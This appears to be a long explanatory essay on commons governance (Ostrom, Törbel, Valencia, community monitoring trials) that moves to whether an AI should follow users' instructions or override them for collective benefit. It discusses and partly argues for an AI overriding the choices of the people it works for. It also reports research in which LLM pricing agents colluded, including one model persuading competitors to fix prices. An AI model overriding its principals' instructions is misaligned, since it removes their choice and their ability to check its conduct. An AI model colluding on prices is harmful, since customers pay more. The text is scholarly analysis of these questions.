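The fishers understood what was happening, and four times in the 1940s they petitioned officials to enforce a 1933 law limiting the number of nets, with some success in 1946. In 1964, an entrepreneur persuaded the local member of parliament to support new nets, and a rival faction leader soon got permission for more. The established owners tried to shut out the 24 newcomers by holding back the last of the old nets and starting the sequence again from net 1. In 1966 this led to a brawl at sea, and police stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets got their turns.

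Ostrom blames the government for leaving the villagers no power to close their own fishery and then refusing to close it for them. A supporter of outside authority could reply that the 1933 limit was a good law and that officials only had to enforce it. Either way, the fishers' skill at sharing the beach didn't help once they couldn't stop others from using it.

### Eight principles

Ostrom could not explain success by any particular rule, because the successful groups had very different ones. Valencia's farmers take turns drawing water, while Alicante's trade rights to it in units as small as a third of a minute. So she looked for broader features that the lasting systems had in common and found eight, the last of which applies only to large or complicated systems.

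| Principle | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Clear limits on the resource and on who may use it | Newcomers who buy land in Törbel get no grazing rights |
| Rules that suit local conditions and match what people take to what they contribute | Owners with more cows do more of the work on the pasture |
| Most users can take part in changing the rules | Törbel's citizens vote on the village statutes |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Valencia's guards work for a syndic whom the farmers elect |
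| Penalties that start small and grow with the offence | Japanese villages began with a little cash or sake and could go as far as banishment |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Valencia's court meets every Thursday |
| A government that lets users organise | Alanya's mayor accepts the fishers' list each year |
| Several layers of organisation | Each Valencian canal runs itself, and the syndics coordinate between canals |

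In Ostrom's account, these features work together because most users are willing to promise that they will follow the rules, except in a dire emergency, as long as most of the others do. Such users are conditional cooperators, people who contribute more when others do.

It also helps explain why users monitor each other. Monitoring takes time, and everyone benefits when it deters a thief, so each user might prefer to leave it to someone else. But a farmer who checks on the neighbours also benefits personally, by learning whether it is still safe to cooperate. Many groups add other rewards. In some Japanese mountain villages, "detectives" patrolled the common forest on horseback and kept the sake they collected from intruders, and the job was among the most prestigious open to a young man.

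The tiny fines are harder to explain. A farmer whose crop is dying would happily pay a few pennies for stolen water, so the money can't be much of a deterrent. Ostrom argues that most offenders normally obey the rules but are in temporary difficulty. Two-thirds of the people on one year's list of offenders at Castellón appeared only once. A small fine shows the offender, and everyone who hears about it, that the guards are paying attention, without turning the offender against the system. People who keep offending face heavier penalties. If this is right, small fines should fail among strangers who care only about their own income, because they have no reputation to lose and no wish to return a favour.

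Real users are also more forgiving than the "Trigger" players in Skyrms's repeated game, who stop cooperating for good after one defection. During the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone in one Japanese village took wood from the commons illegally and knew that their neighbours did too. Inspectors kept quiet out of sympathy. The villagers took only what they desperately needed, and the commons survived.

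Users who write the rules can draw on knowledge that officials lack, choose rules that are easy to enforce, and make sensible exceptions. A detective in the village of Hirano once caught thirty people in the closed forest, including heads of leading households. They were cutting poles for their vegetables because they thought the headman had set the opening day too late to save the crop. The village had them donate to its school instead of imposing the usual fine of sake. But Ostrom doesn't think a say in the rules is enough to make people obey them. A farmer who voted for a water limit in spring can still be tempted to break it in August, and the people who signed Törbel's articles in 1483 could not commit their great-grandchildren to obeying them.

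### Tests of the theory

Ostrom compared 14 arrangements, counting a few places twice because their rules had changed. The lasting ones had every principle that applied to them, and none of the failures had more than three. It is unsurprising that the lasting ones fit, since she derived the principles from most of them. The failures are a better test, but there were only five.

In 2010 Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 later studies and found that Ostrom's principles held up well. They also divided three of the principles in two, as Resilience Alliance's *Revisiting Ostrom's Design principles for community-based Natural Resource Management* explains. For example, they separated clear limits on the resource from clear limits on its users. This makes sense for a fishery where everyone knows who holds a licence but the fish swim away. The reviewers were colleagues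 of Ostrom's, and they searched her research centre's library as well as the standard databases. A bigger limitation is that they combined case studies. A group that is already doing well may find it easier to pay guards and hold meetings, so the principles could partly be results of success.

Also in 2010, Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld tested the mechanism among 49 groups that manage forests in Ethiopia. Members played a public goods game in which they said how much they would give for each amount their partner might give. About a third were conditional cooperators, and that share varied widely between groups. Groups with more of them had forests in better condition, measured by the number of healthy young trees per hectare. The conditional cooperators also spent more time on patrol. Similarly, villagers in Nepal who gave more in a public goods game were more likely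 to have planted trees in their community forest in the previous month.

A healthy forest might make people more cooperative, or the forest's health and people's cooperation might both depend on something else about the village. Rustagi tested this in *The Interdependence of Formal Rules and Civic Capital*. Rules on cattle were linked to more young broadleaf trees, especially the species cattle like best, but made no difference to conifers, which cattle avoid. A general advantage, such as better soil or a richer village, would probably have helped the conifers too. The rules worked because civic-minded members enforced them, so a forest needed both the rules and members willing to enforce them.

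Groups that choose to monitor may also have been more cooperative from the start. Slough, Rubenson and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts* by assigning monitoring at random. They introduced it in 400 communities in Brazil, China, Costa Rica, Liberia, Peru and Uganda, and compared these with 347 others. Their partners trained and paid local monitors to report on a forest or water source, then shared the reports with residents. The researchers measured deforestation, water pollution and the electricity used by wells, and also asked people for their opinions.

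After a year or a little more, the monitored communities were using their resources somewhat less. Residents also knew more about the resources and were more satisfied. In a policy brief with the same title, Bhumi Purohit reports that the effects were largest where overuse had been worst. People's willingness to help protect the resource rose in Liberia but fell in Peru. In five of the countries, at least 80% of the communities kept up the monitoring in every quarter. The exception was Brazil. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* reports that communities that found it hard to coordinate were less likely to start, so a programme meant to help people organise may miss those who need it most.

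This is the best causal evidence for any of Ostrom's eight principles, but it concerns only one of them, in a form that outsiders designed and paid for. Monitors whom users pick and pay themselves might do better, or might stop after a month. The experiments don't show which, and they covered only a year, compared with five centuries at Törbel.

Community management is now too common to judge by its famous successes. Bhusal, Parajuli and Sills (2025), in *What drives participation in community-based forest management?*, cite an estimate that it covers 14% of the world's forests, and 28% of those in low- and middle-income countries. *Enabling conditions for conservation on Indigenous and community lands* reviews 182 studies, of which 118 discuss forest cover but only 24 soil quality. It looks for the conditions behind good results, not whether a government or a private owner would have managed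 the same land better. *The Effects of Land Management Policies on the Environment and People*, the plan for a new systematic review, comes closer to that question. It covers the effects and costs of community management, land rights and protected areas in poorer countries, and draws on a collection of more than 1,600 evaluations and reviews.

Pooled studies of co-management in fisheries are less encouraging. Fishers followed the rules better and had more influence, but they had less access to the fish, and fish stocks were in worse condition. Fishers may still catch too much even when they feel they have a say.

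### Survivors and local bosses

Ostrom chose her oldest cases because they had lasted. For every village like Törbel, there may have been several that ruined their pasture and left no records. She acknowledged this, writing that such cases demonstrate "the feasibility (but obviously not the likelihood)" of self-government. They refute the claim that only the state or a private owner can save a commons, but a government can't use them to estimate how often self-government will succeed.

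The same caution applies to Margaret McKean's research on Japan, which Ostrom cites. McKean found no common land there that suffered ecological destruction while it was still a commons. But villages have sold or divided most of the land they once shared, and they may have got rid of the commons they were managing badly. The groups that lasted also had an easier task than many others, because their members didn't differ much in wealth, ethnicity or skills and expected their children to farm the same land.

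Local control can also mean control by the richest people in the village. On the Kirindi Oya irrigation project in Sri Lanka, local officials were supposed to punish farmers who wasted water. The farmers paid these officials with a share of the crop, but many of the farmers were tenants who had no part in selecting them. The officials depended on the large landowners for their jobs. In Mawelle, the faction leaders who bought up shares in the nets also used those shares to give work to their followers.

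Ostrom's third principle, that most users can help change the rules, gives some protection against this. It doesn't protect third parties, who are affected by an agreement but not party to it. Törbel's rules served the pasture and the citizens who voted on them, but they served a newcomer who had bought a farm there less well. Handing power to the central government may not help, since in Mawelle the politically connected got their way through a member of parliament. Still, a fair test of self-government must consider who had a vote as well as whether the commons survived.

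### When governments help and when they interfere

Self-governing groups rely on the state more than their name suggests. Nepal nationalised its forests to protect them. Villagers who had looked after their local woods lost control of them, distrusted the government and began to cut as much as they could. In 1978 Nepal started returning forests to the villages, with encouraging results. In Canada, fishers who expected the government to limit licences rushed to get them. The number of registered fishers in Newfoundland rose from 15,351 in 1974 to 35,080 in 1980, although one researcher estimated that only 11,197 were actually fishing.

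Leaving users alone isn't always enough. Cudney-Bueno and Basurto (2009), in *Lack of Cross-Scale Linkages Reduces Robustness of Community-Based Fisheries Management*, followed fishers in Mexico's Gulf of California who set up their own marine reserves. Their catch limits and patrols made shellfish noticeably more plentiful. News of this spread along the coast, and outsiders came to poach. Without government backing to keep the outsiders out, the local fishers stopped following their own rules.

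*Community-led landscape regeneration* notes that the law often fails to recognise customary rights to land. Some people defend such rights by political means. *Social movements as key actors in governing the commons* (2018), a review of 81 cases, found that protecting community rights was one of the most important things social movements did for commons.

Hobbes's followers can reasonably claim these cases as support, since the users needed a power above them, though that power did a different job from the one Hobbes had in mind. Around Los Angeles, so many people were pumping groundwater that seawater had begun to seep in. The pumpers negotiated limits among themselves, used the courts to make them binding and set up public water districts to help run the basins. They made most of the rules themselves and relied on the state for judges and legal powers. Ostrom had studied this for her doctorate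 in the 1960s, and in 1987 her student William Blomquist found the arrangements still working well. Ostrom thought that most successful systems were similar mixtures, and that arguments about "the state" or "the market" overlooked them.

### From villages to the atmosphere

Ostrom's largest case had about 15,000 users, and each of her cases lay within one country. She accepted that the pessimistic models work well for large resources whose users don't communicate and can't easily change the rules. Her examples were the collapse of the Pacific sardine and Antarctic blue whale populations.

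Her best evidence on scale comes from the Mojave Desert, near Los Angeles. Its water users had courts, the right to organise and ways of making collective decisions. But they shared 15 groundwater basins, only some of them connected, in a county bigger than any of the nine smallest US states. A single agency tried to settle everyone's water rights in one lawsuit and dealt mainly with the largest pumpers. People disagreed about whether some basins were short of water. The lawsuit stopped in 1974 without an agreement, and the pumping continued.

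Ostrom thought that the agency should have broken the problem into smaller ones. Valencia's farmers do this by handling thefts canal by canal, while the syndics meet to plan for a drought. Political scientists call an arrangement polycentric when it has many centres of decision, each with some independence. A local group can fit its rules to local conditions, and a larger body can deal with problems that cross its borders. The Mexican fishers governed themselves locally but had no larger body to deal with such problems.

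The high seas and the climate are much harder cases. No country can keep others' carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere, and no world government exists to enforce what countries agree. Ostrom nevertheless warned against waiting for one global authority to solve climate change. She argued that cities, regions and countries could start on their own, because cutting emissions often has local benefits such as cleaner air, and because people who see others acting become more willing to act.

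The argument about local benefits applies to only some of the emissions cuts worth making. Suppose a city could cut its emissions at a cost of 10 and prevent 100 in damage worldwide. The city's share of that benefit might be 1, and cleaner air might be worth another 6 to its residents. It would gain 7 and spend 10, so acting would leave it 3 worse off. If cleaner air were worth 10, the city would gain more than it spent and would need no agreement with anyone. Local action therefore delivers the cuts whose local benefits exceed their cost, and the others remain a collective action failure.

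For those, a polycentric approach depends on countries being conditional cooperators, as many of the Ethiopian villagers were. The Paris climate agreement works roughly on this assumption. Governments choose their own targets and report on their progress, and none of them can fine another for falling short. They can see what the others are doing, which Ostrom's farmers also needed. But a large country that burns too much coal has less to fear from its neighbours than a farmer in Valencia who takes too much water, because the farmer has to face the neighbours on Thursday and may need their help in the next drought.

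## The case for following the choices people actually make

Valencia's farmers had to persuade each other to cut back, and so did the governments that met in Paris. An AI that held all four players' tokens could put them all in the shared pot without persuading anyone, against its instructions. People who think it should follow its instructions and keep the tokens accept that the players would end up with less. They doubt that an AI can tell when overriding people's choices would leave them all better off, and they think the decision belongs to those people even when the AI is right.

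### What a planner doesn't know

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic argument for leaving decisions to people with local knowledge. A planner with all the facts could work out the best use of everything in an economy, but those facts are spread among millions of people. They are often facts about "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which ship is about to sail half-empty. In Hayek's example, when a source of tin is lost, the price rises and users everywhere economise, though hardly any of them know why. This happens without anyone having to collect or rank their reasons for wanting tin.

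Suppose the homes on one street share a cable that overloads at six in the evening, and one AI runs all their heating. It might reasonably infer that the residents would agree to turn the heating down by a fifth. But one household has a newborn baby, and has told the AI to keep the house at 21 degrees without mentioning the baby. If electricity cost more at six, that household could pay the higher price and others could wait until eight.

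An AI that reads people's messages might know about the baby, so Hayek's argument is weaker against it than against the planners of 1945. The argument has a bigger weakness in the token game. A player who cares only about income will keep all 20 tokens whether each token in the project returns 0.9 to them or nothing, so the instruction "keep everything" reveals very little about what the project is worth to that player. The price of tin does carry such information, but fishers in an open-access fishery pay nothing for the losses they cause other boats. Hayek accepted this limit, and in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) he gave deforestation and factory smoke as cases that the price system can't handle.

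This makes the players' choices harder to defend as wise, but also dangerous to override. Suppose three players get back 0.4 for each token in the project and the fourth gets nothing. If the AI puts in all 80 tokens, the group's total rises to 96, with 32 for each of the three players, but the fourth loses everything because of a guess. All four had given the same instruction. Coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and thought longer, would rely even more on such guesses.

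Most AI assistants also work for one person at a time. If an AI holds only one player's tokens and gives them away for the good of the group, that player loses 12 tokens and the others gain 8 each. The player would then probably look for a different assistant.

### Whose tokens are they?

Some people would object to the AI's generosity even if its guess were right. The philosopher Robert Nozick held in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights limit what others may do to a person, however good the results. He imagined a neighbourhood whose residents take turns running a public address system for a day, playing records and telling stories. One resident has enjoyed the broadcasts for 138 days when their own turn comes. Nozick thought this resident had no duty to give up the day, because the neighbours can't put someone in their debt by providing benefits the person never asked for.

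The economist Amartya Sen had already shown, in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), that respecting such rights can lead to an outcome that everyone likes less than an available alternative. In his example, a prude and another man have a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* between them. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the other man enjoy it. The other man would like to read it, but would like it even better if the prude had to. If each decides only about his own reading, the prude leaves the book alone and the other man reads it, although both would have preferred that only the prude read it.

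Nozick replied that rights settle some matters before society chooses among the remaining options, rather than being one more thing to weigh in that choice. On that view, an AI may not make the prude read the book, though the two men are free to sign a contract about it.

This argument works better for the tokens than for fishing, because the players own their tokens before the game begins, while nobody owns a cod before catching it. Nozick himself required that people who take something unowned leave others no worse off, and adding a boat to a crowded fishery may well violate that condition.

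### Who answers for the result

If a fisher tells an AI to exceed the quota and the AI obeys, a court can fine the fisher. If the AI decides on its own to exceed the quota, or to leave the fisher's quota uncaught for the good of the fleet, it is less clear who should be held responsible. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that people who deploy AI agents or give them resources should remain identifiable and accountable for the effects. This is easier when there is a written instruction that anyone can compare with what the agent did.

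No such record exists for an agreement that people would have made but didn't. Großmann makes a similar point about intentions, which must be fixed beforehand or almost any bad result can later pass for "unintended." A dishonest developer could exploit this. If the common project were a subscription to the developer's own service, an AI with permission to override its users for their joint benefit could sign up all four and claim they would have agreed to it. A player who said "keep my 20 tokens" can check whether the AI complied by looking at the balance.

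Accountability works less well against collective action failures, because each of the four players can fully and honestly explain keeping 20 tokens, and a court would find nothing to punish.

### Dilemmas worth keeping

If the two prisoners in the original prisoner's dilemma are guilty, their neighbours are probably glad that they don't both stay silent. Competition authorities create this dilemma on purpose by offering immunity to the first cartel member who confesses.

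A price war has the same structure. Suppose two bakers can each make a cake for 4. Ninety customers would pay at least 10 for one, and ten more would pay 9. Everyone buys from the cheaper baker, or half go to each if the prices are equal. The bakers' profits are then:

| Price war | Other charges 10 | Other charges 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Charge 10 | 270, 270 | 0, 400 |
| Charge 8 | 400, 0 | 200, 200 |

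Charging 8 is each baker's dominant strategy, but the two would earn 140 more between them if they both charged 10. An AI that pursued the outcome they would agree on would be running a cartel. Ninety customers would each pay 2 more, and the other ten would go without a cake that they value at 9 and could have bought for 8. The customers would lose 190 in total, 50 more than the bakers would gain.

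Defenders of the agreed outcome can answer that the imagined negotiation should include the customers too. That seems right, but then the AI has to decide who else to include, which it wouldn't have to do if it left the price war alone. Others with a stake might include the flour mill, the bakers' employees and a third baker who would open a shop if prices rose.

### Machines that learned to keep prices high

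Sellers who let software set their prices may escape the price war without intending to. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had simple learning programs compete in a simulated market. The programs started with no information about the market, couldn't communicate, and learned by trying prices and tracking the resulting profits. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, two competing programs typically made about 85% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would make over ordinary competition. With three sellers the figure was 64%, and with four it was 56%. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, its rival cut too, and then both gradually raised their prices again, which is a more forgiving version of the "Trigger" strategy.

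Language models can collude without spending hundreds of thousands of rounds learning how, something no real shop could do. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told models such as GPT-4 to seek long-run profit and said nothing about colluding. Within a few hundred rounds the models were charging well above competitive prices, and some of their written plans mentioned wanting to avoid a price war. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected prices. For example, models charged less when told that a lower price would sell more units.

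Communication makes collusion easier. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) found that AI sellers colluded more when they could message each other, though some models were more likely to collude than others. In February 2026 the testing company Andon Labs described a simulated competition between vending machine businesses. Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's newest model, had instructions to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. It wrote to its competitors and persuaded them to fix prices.

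Experiments with a few identical sellers may exaggerate the danger of collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that collusion between language models weakened when there were more sellers, and when sellers differed in patience or in the data they had. The best field evidence concerns older software at German petrol stations. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found that where two stations competed, margins rose only after both had adopted pricing algorithms. They had to infer which stations had adopted them from sudden changes in how the stations set prices, so the result is only suggestive.

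These findings are awkward for people who want an AI simply to follow instructions. The sellers' agents pursued profit as instructed, and customers paid higher prices. Following instructions didn't preserve the dilemma that pushes sellers to undercut each other. It also left no one clearly responsible, since no seller in the experiments of Fish and colleagues had asked for collusion, and American law generally allows high prices that come about without an agreement. An AI that sought the outcome the sellers would agree on would be worse for customers, because it would collude on purpose, but customers also need protection from an AI that follows its seller's instructions.

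### The rules developers have published

In AI design, following actual choices is close to what Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call direct alignment, in which a system pursues goals consistent with its operator's, whatever it does to other people. The match isn't exact, because a person's goals can differ from their instructions. A socially aligned system instead pursues goals consistent with society's and takes account of everyone it affects. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a common assumption that an AI with several users should maximise the satisfaction of their combined preferences. An AI that only carries out each user's instructions doesn't have to combine their preferences.

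OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a similar case. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. Benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but it doesn't want models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. Instead, they follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. If OpenAI trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for an enormous number of people. So a model should help a user write a business plan for a tobacco company without first asking for an ethical justification.

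Users can't override the hard rules, which mostly forbid models from contributing to catastrophes or direct physical harm, breaking the law, or undermining the chain of command. Tobacco kills many people, but these rules don't forbid a model from helping with a business plan for a legal tobacco company.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values as well as instructions, so that they can use judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. Faithfulness to human intent is now one of five core values, along with harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and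 care includes attention to the people affected.

That sounds like a move towards social alignment, but probably a small one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't help with difficult cases. The token game is a difficult case because anyone can foresee what happens if all four players keep their tokens, but it would be odd to say that a player harms the others by not giving them something.

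Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, leaves more to the model's judgement. Claude should weigh harm to third parties and to society against the benefits of helping. If it acts for one side in a negotiation, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests. It should take care not to damage the institutions people use to govern themselves and debate. It should refuse to help with an illegitimate seizure of power, much as soldiers or officials might.

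Claude may decline a task openly, as a conscientious objector would, but it shouldn't pretend to comply and then do something else. In the token game, a player whose AI openly refuses to keep the tokens can take them back and keep them. If the AI puts them into the project, the player no longer has that choice. Neither company's rules require a model to give away tokens that their owner has told it to keep.

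Both companies' rules work best when a single request does visible harm, but Großmann describes harm that comes from many requests together. Sending hundreds of comments or applications to a public body used to take time and money. AI makes it so quick and cheap that the volume can overwhelm an office set up to handle what people could send unaided. No citizen who asks for help with a comment has done anything wrong, even if a hundred thousand others ask too. Anthropic does ask Claude to imagine all the people who might plausibly send the same message, and to choose its answer as if setting a policy. This is mainly meant to catch requests that a few of those people would misuse. Claude could also use the exercise to consider what would happen if everyone got what they asked for, but that would take it some way from following people's actual choices.

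### Four loyal agents and a bad result

Even if every member of a group has a directly aligned AI, the group may not get what it wants, as with the four loyal agents in the token game. Korinek and Balwit give the example of a developer whose recommendation model keeps people on a social network, as intended, but also makes them more politically polarised. The developer finds out and changes nothing, so the model is still directly aligned with the developer. They would fix such problems largely from outside the AI system, through laws, social norms and markets, though they also want new norms that apply to AI systems directly. Much of this is compatible with an obedient AI, provided somebody makes the laws.

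In Großmann's version of the argument, alignment "does not compose", meaning that a guarantee about each system doesn't carry over to a group of them. He cites an experiment in which organisations of several AI agents met business goals better than single agents did, but scored worse on ethics. He acknowledges that none of the studies he cites shows that the agents were perfectly aligned individually, so some of the bad results may come from flaws in the individual systems. The token game doesn't have that problem, so it is better evidence for the logical point itself. Großmann adds that aligning the group only moves the difficulty up a level. The two bakers illustrate this, since their customers have reason to fear pricing agents that cooperate perfectly with each other.

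The most alarming form of the objection comes from the AI researcher Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, and the debate that followed. Critch thinks giving everyone a loyal AI amounts to "turning up the volume" on what each person is already doing, which could speed up a destructive result. His next post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells a story about companies that hand their management to AI to avoid falling behind. They trade with each other faster and faster until their boards and governments can't follow what they are doing, and eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need. Critch retells the story with engineers replaced before managers, and again with banks that keep pace. Each version ends the same way because competition drives the outcome, regardless of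 which company or machine takes the next step.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, replied that people already have ways of dealing with such conflicts. AI systems could represent individuals in markets and democracies, work for firms and governments, and help negotiate and draft agreements. He also thought the machines in Critch's story were failing their own shareholders, because a loyal AI chief executive would explain to the board where things were heading.

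Critch answered that each board had told its AI to stop checking in because slow companies lose, even though each wished every other board would slow down as well. Christiano considers it a standard case of misalignment when an AI keeps a board content from day to day but drifts away from what the board really wants.

Both have a point. In the token game, explaining the situation to a player doesn't help by itself, since keeping the tokens still pays more. Critch's boards could likewise be fully informed and still race. Christiano's stronger point is that AI negotiators could lower the cost of contracts like that of Ostrom's two herders, so that many more would be worth signing. But Critch's boards would have to bargain with every competitor, including companies that don't exist yet, and Mawelle's net owners never managed to bind the newcomers.

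Christiano's reply also weakens the argument from price wars. An AI that is good at helping fishers agree on a catch limit will also be good at helping bakers agree on a price, and loyalty to its users gives it no reason to treat the two requests differently. The hard rule against breaking the law does give it a reason, at least where price-fixing is illegal and the AI recognises it.

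## The case for following the outcome people would agree on

The boards in Critch's story told their AI managers to keep racing, although each board genuinely wanted all the boards to slow down. Supporters of following the outcome people would agree on think an AI should act on such wishes. They argue that this overrules no one, because every board would have signed a binding agreement to slow down if one had been available.

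### Mill's nine-hour day

The classic version of this argument is in Mill's *The Principles of Political Economy*, the source of the example about factory workers and the nine-hour day. Mill thought governments should usually leave people alone, but the workers were one of his exceptions. They need the law "to give effect to" their own judgement of their interests, because none of them can do that alone.

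He assumes that daily wages would stay about the same if everyone worked nine hours instead of ten, and that the workers generally believe this. Suppose a ten-hour day pays 100, and each worker values a free hour as much as 5 in wages. Someone who stops at nine hours while the others work ten loses a tenth of the wage, if the employer keeps them on at all. If the others stop at nine, hourly pay rises to about 11, and someone who works a tenth hour earns that on top of the full 100. Counting the free hour, a worker's day is then worth:

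| | Others work ten hours | Others work nine hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work ten hours | 100 | 111 |
| Work nine hours | 95 | 105 |

Working ten hours is each worker's dominant strategy, but they would all be better off if everyone worked nine. A promise to stop at nine probably wouldn't last. A worker gains 6 by breaking it if everyone else keeps it and 5 if nobody else does, and Mill saw that the temptation grows as more people comply.

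Mill would have liked shorter hours to spread by custom, with anyone who wanted to work longer free to do so. But he expected so many workers to take the extra hour that the higher hourly pay would disappear. Those who had cut their day to nine hours would then have to go back to ten, and everyone would be working the old hours for the old wage. In that case the workers might have no remedy except a law, though he added that he wouldn't recommend one under the conditions of his day.

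Mill's argument for the nine-hour law depends on the workers' own opinion, and it fails if they don't want shorter hours. A paternalist would limit hours out of a belief that workers misjudge what is good for them. Mill rejected that kind of reasoning about adults' private affairs, and thought that people usually understand their own business better than a government does. One way to tell the two kinds of law apart is to ask whether people want the law repealed or only want a personal exemption. Each worker in the table would gain 6 from a personal exemption but lose 5 from repeal. Someone who enjoys a drink at home would gain from the repeal of a paternalist ban on alcohol, whatever their neighbours did.

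The difference becomes less clear if wages fall a little. If the nine-hour day paid 97, a worker who values the free hour at 5 would still gain 2. A worker with debts, who values it at 1, would lose 2. The law would then give effect to most workers' judgement and overrule that of the rest.

Mill's other, more troubling example is Edward Gibbon Wakefield's plan for colonial land. Wakefield wanted governments to put a high price on unoccupied land, so that new settlers would work for wages for some years before they could buy farms. The money would pay for more workers to emigrate. Mill argued that every settler would gain from the roads and markets this labour made possible, but only if the others waited too. When critics replied that settlers were the best judges of their own interests, he accused them of misunderstanding the principle.

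But Mill had supposed that the factory workers were convinced of the benefits, whereas Wakefield was inferring what settlers in the colonies would accept. A labourer who expected never to earn enough for a farm had good reason to refuse, and Wakefield left the people who already lived on much of this land out of his calculation. An AI that works out for itself what a group would agree to is in a position closer to Wakefield's than to the workers'.

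### Hockey helmets

In 1969 the ice hockey player Ted Green suffered a serious head injury from an opponent's stick. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) begins with a *Newsweek* report on why other players still didn't wear helmets. Some were vain or feared ridicule, and many thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One player admitted it was foolish not to wear one, but said he didn't "because the other guys don't". If the league required helmets, he said, "nobody would mind".

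Green's teammate Don Awrey announced that he would start wearing a helmet, whatever anybody said. Schelling, an economist, noted that television viewers in Boston could see he hadn't. Awrey's behaviour was therefore a poor guide to his own plans, let alone to the rule he would have liked. Taipei Times (2005) reports that players almost always favour a helmet rule in secret ballots, though Schelling's 1973 evidence was what players had told the magazine.

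A rule can also change how a choice feels. Schelling pointed out that a hockey player who chooses to wear a helmet may look timid, while a baseball player who has to wear one to bat does not. If ridicule is the only problem, nobody gains by taking off a helmet once all the players wear them, so the agreement needs no policing. But if playing without a helmet gives a player an advantage, the league has to enforce the rule.

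Schelling noted that racketeers and would-be monopolists also have dilemmas of this kind to solve. Mill's workers are like the two bakers, since they agree to sell less labour at a higher price, at their employers' expense. Shorter hours may well be worth that cost, but we can't tell from the workers' agreement alone.

### A code for everyone

Some philosophers have argued that the prisoner's dilemma shows self-interest to be irrational. Parfit imagines two groups arguing about this. Members of one always help each other and boast that they are better off even in selfish terms. Members of the other reply that each of them makes the best choice available, and that their only misfortune is that "in our group, there are no fools" to take advantage of. Parfit thinks this is a good defence, because self-interest is a theory about what each person has reason to do.

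The defence fails if the question is how everyone should act. A selfish person who could choose the code of conduct that schools teach to all children would reject selfishness, because they would be better off among people who cooperate. Parfit thinks the self-interest theory applies to everyone but isn't meant to work well when everyone follows it. He expects more of a moral theory, so he counts it as a fault if everyone's moral aims become harder to achieve when everyone follows the theory.

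Ordinary morality gives people different aims, so when everyone follows it, they can all achieve their aims less well. Poor fishermen who each catch a little more to feed their own children can leave all the children hungrier. Two lawyers who each put their own client first can get both clients longer sentences. Parfit argues that in such cases they should all do what best achieves the aims of each. A single fisherman can't be sure what the others will do, but he should hold back if enough of them do too.

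Parfit was writing about people, but his distinction also helps with AI. An assistant that works for one token player is like one of the lawyers. A company that writes a single rule for a model with many users is more like the person who chooses what schools teach. "Do whatever each user asks" can be good advice for one assistant but a bad rule for all of them, if their users' requests work against one another. The company has a reason to want a better rule even if it cares only about what its users want.

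### A thousand isolated booths

Budolfson (2024), in *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating*, objects that no plausible morality could pass Parfit's test. In one of his cases, a thousand people in separate booths each choose A or B. Each person gets 99 units of good if everyone chooses A, and 100 if everyone chooses B. If the choices are mixed, those who chose A get 10 and those who chose B lose 100,000.

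Everyone is better off if everyone chooses B, but choosing B is worth the risk only for someone more than 99.9% sure that all 999 others will choose it too. Budolfson concludes that morality requires each person to choose A. He stipulates that everyone knows the facts and knows that the others will do what morality requires, so neither ignorance nor wickedness causes the worse result. Similarly, everyone in a stampede would be safer if the whole crowd stopped, but someone who stops alone gets trampled and helps nobody.

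These cases make it hard to defend the claim that following morality can never leave everyone worse off. They also show that acting on the outcome people would agree on can be dangerous. Everybody in the stampede would sign a binding agreement to stop, but no such agreement exists, and a person who stops anyway may die.

An AI can avoid this danger if it controls all the choices. If it fills in the form in every booth, it can safely choose B for everyone, but if even one booth is outside its control, it should probably choose A. In the token game, an AI that puts all its players' tokens in the project helps them if it acts for three players, but hurts them if it acts for only two and the others keep theirs. The case for acting on an agreement people never made is therefore much stronger when the AI acts for the whole group.

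### Futures that almost no one would choose

Competition can settle much larger matters than working hours. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The spread of farming may have been an example. Farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win when they fought hunter-gatherers over territory. The hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming themselves. Early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but no one could choose for humanity as a whole.

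In one possible future Assadi describes, digital minds do most of the world's work and make most of its decisions. If they compete without limits, those that work hardest might copy themselves the most, until their goals no longer resemble anyone's original intentions. In an extreme version, which Assadi takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, they lose consciousness because it doesn't help them compete.

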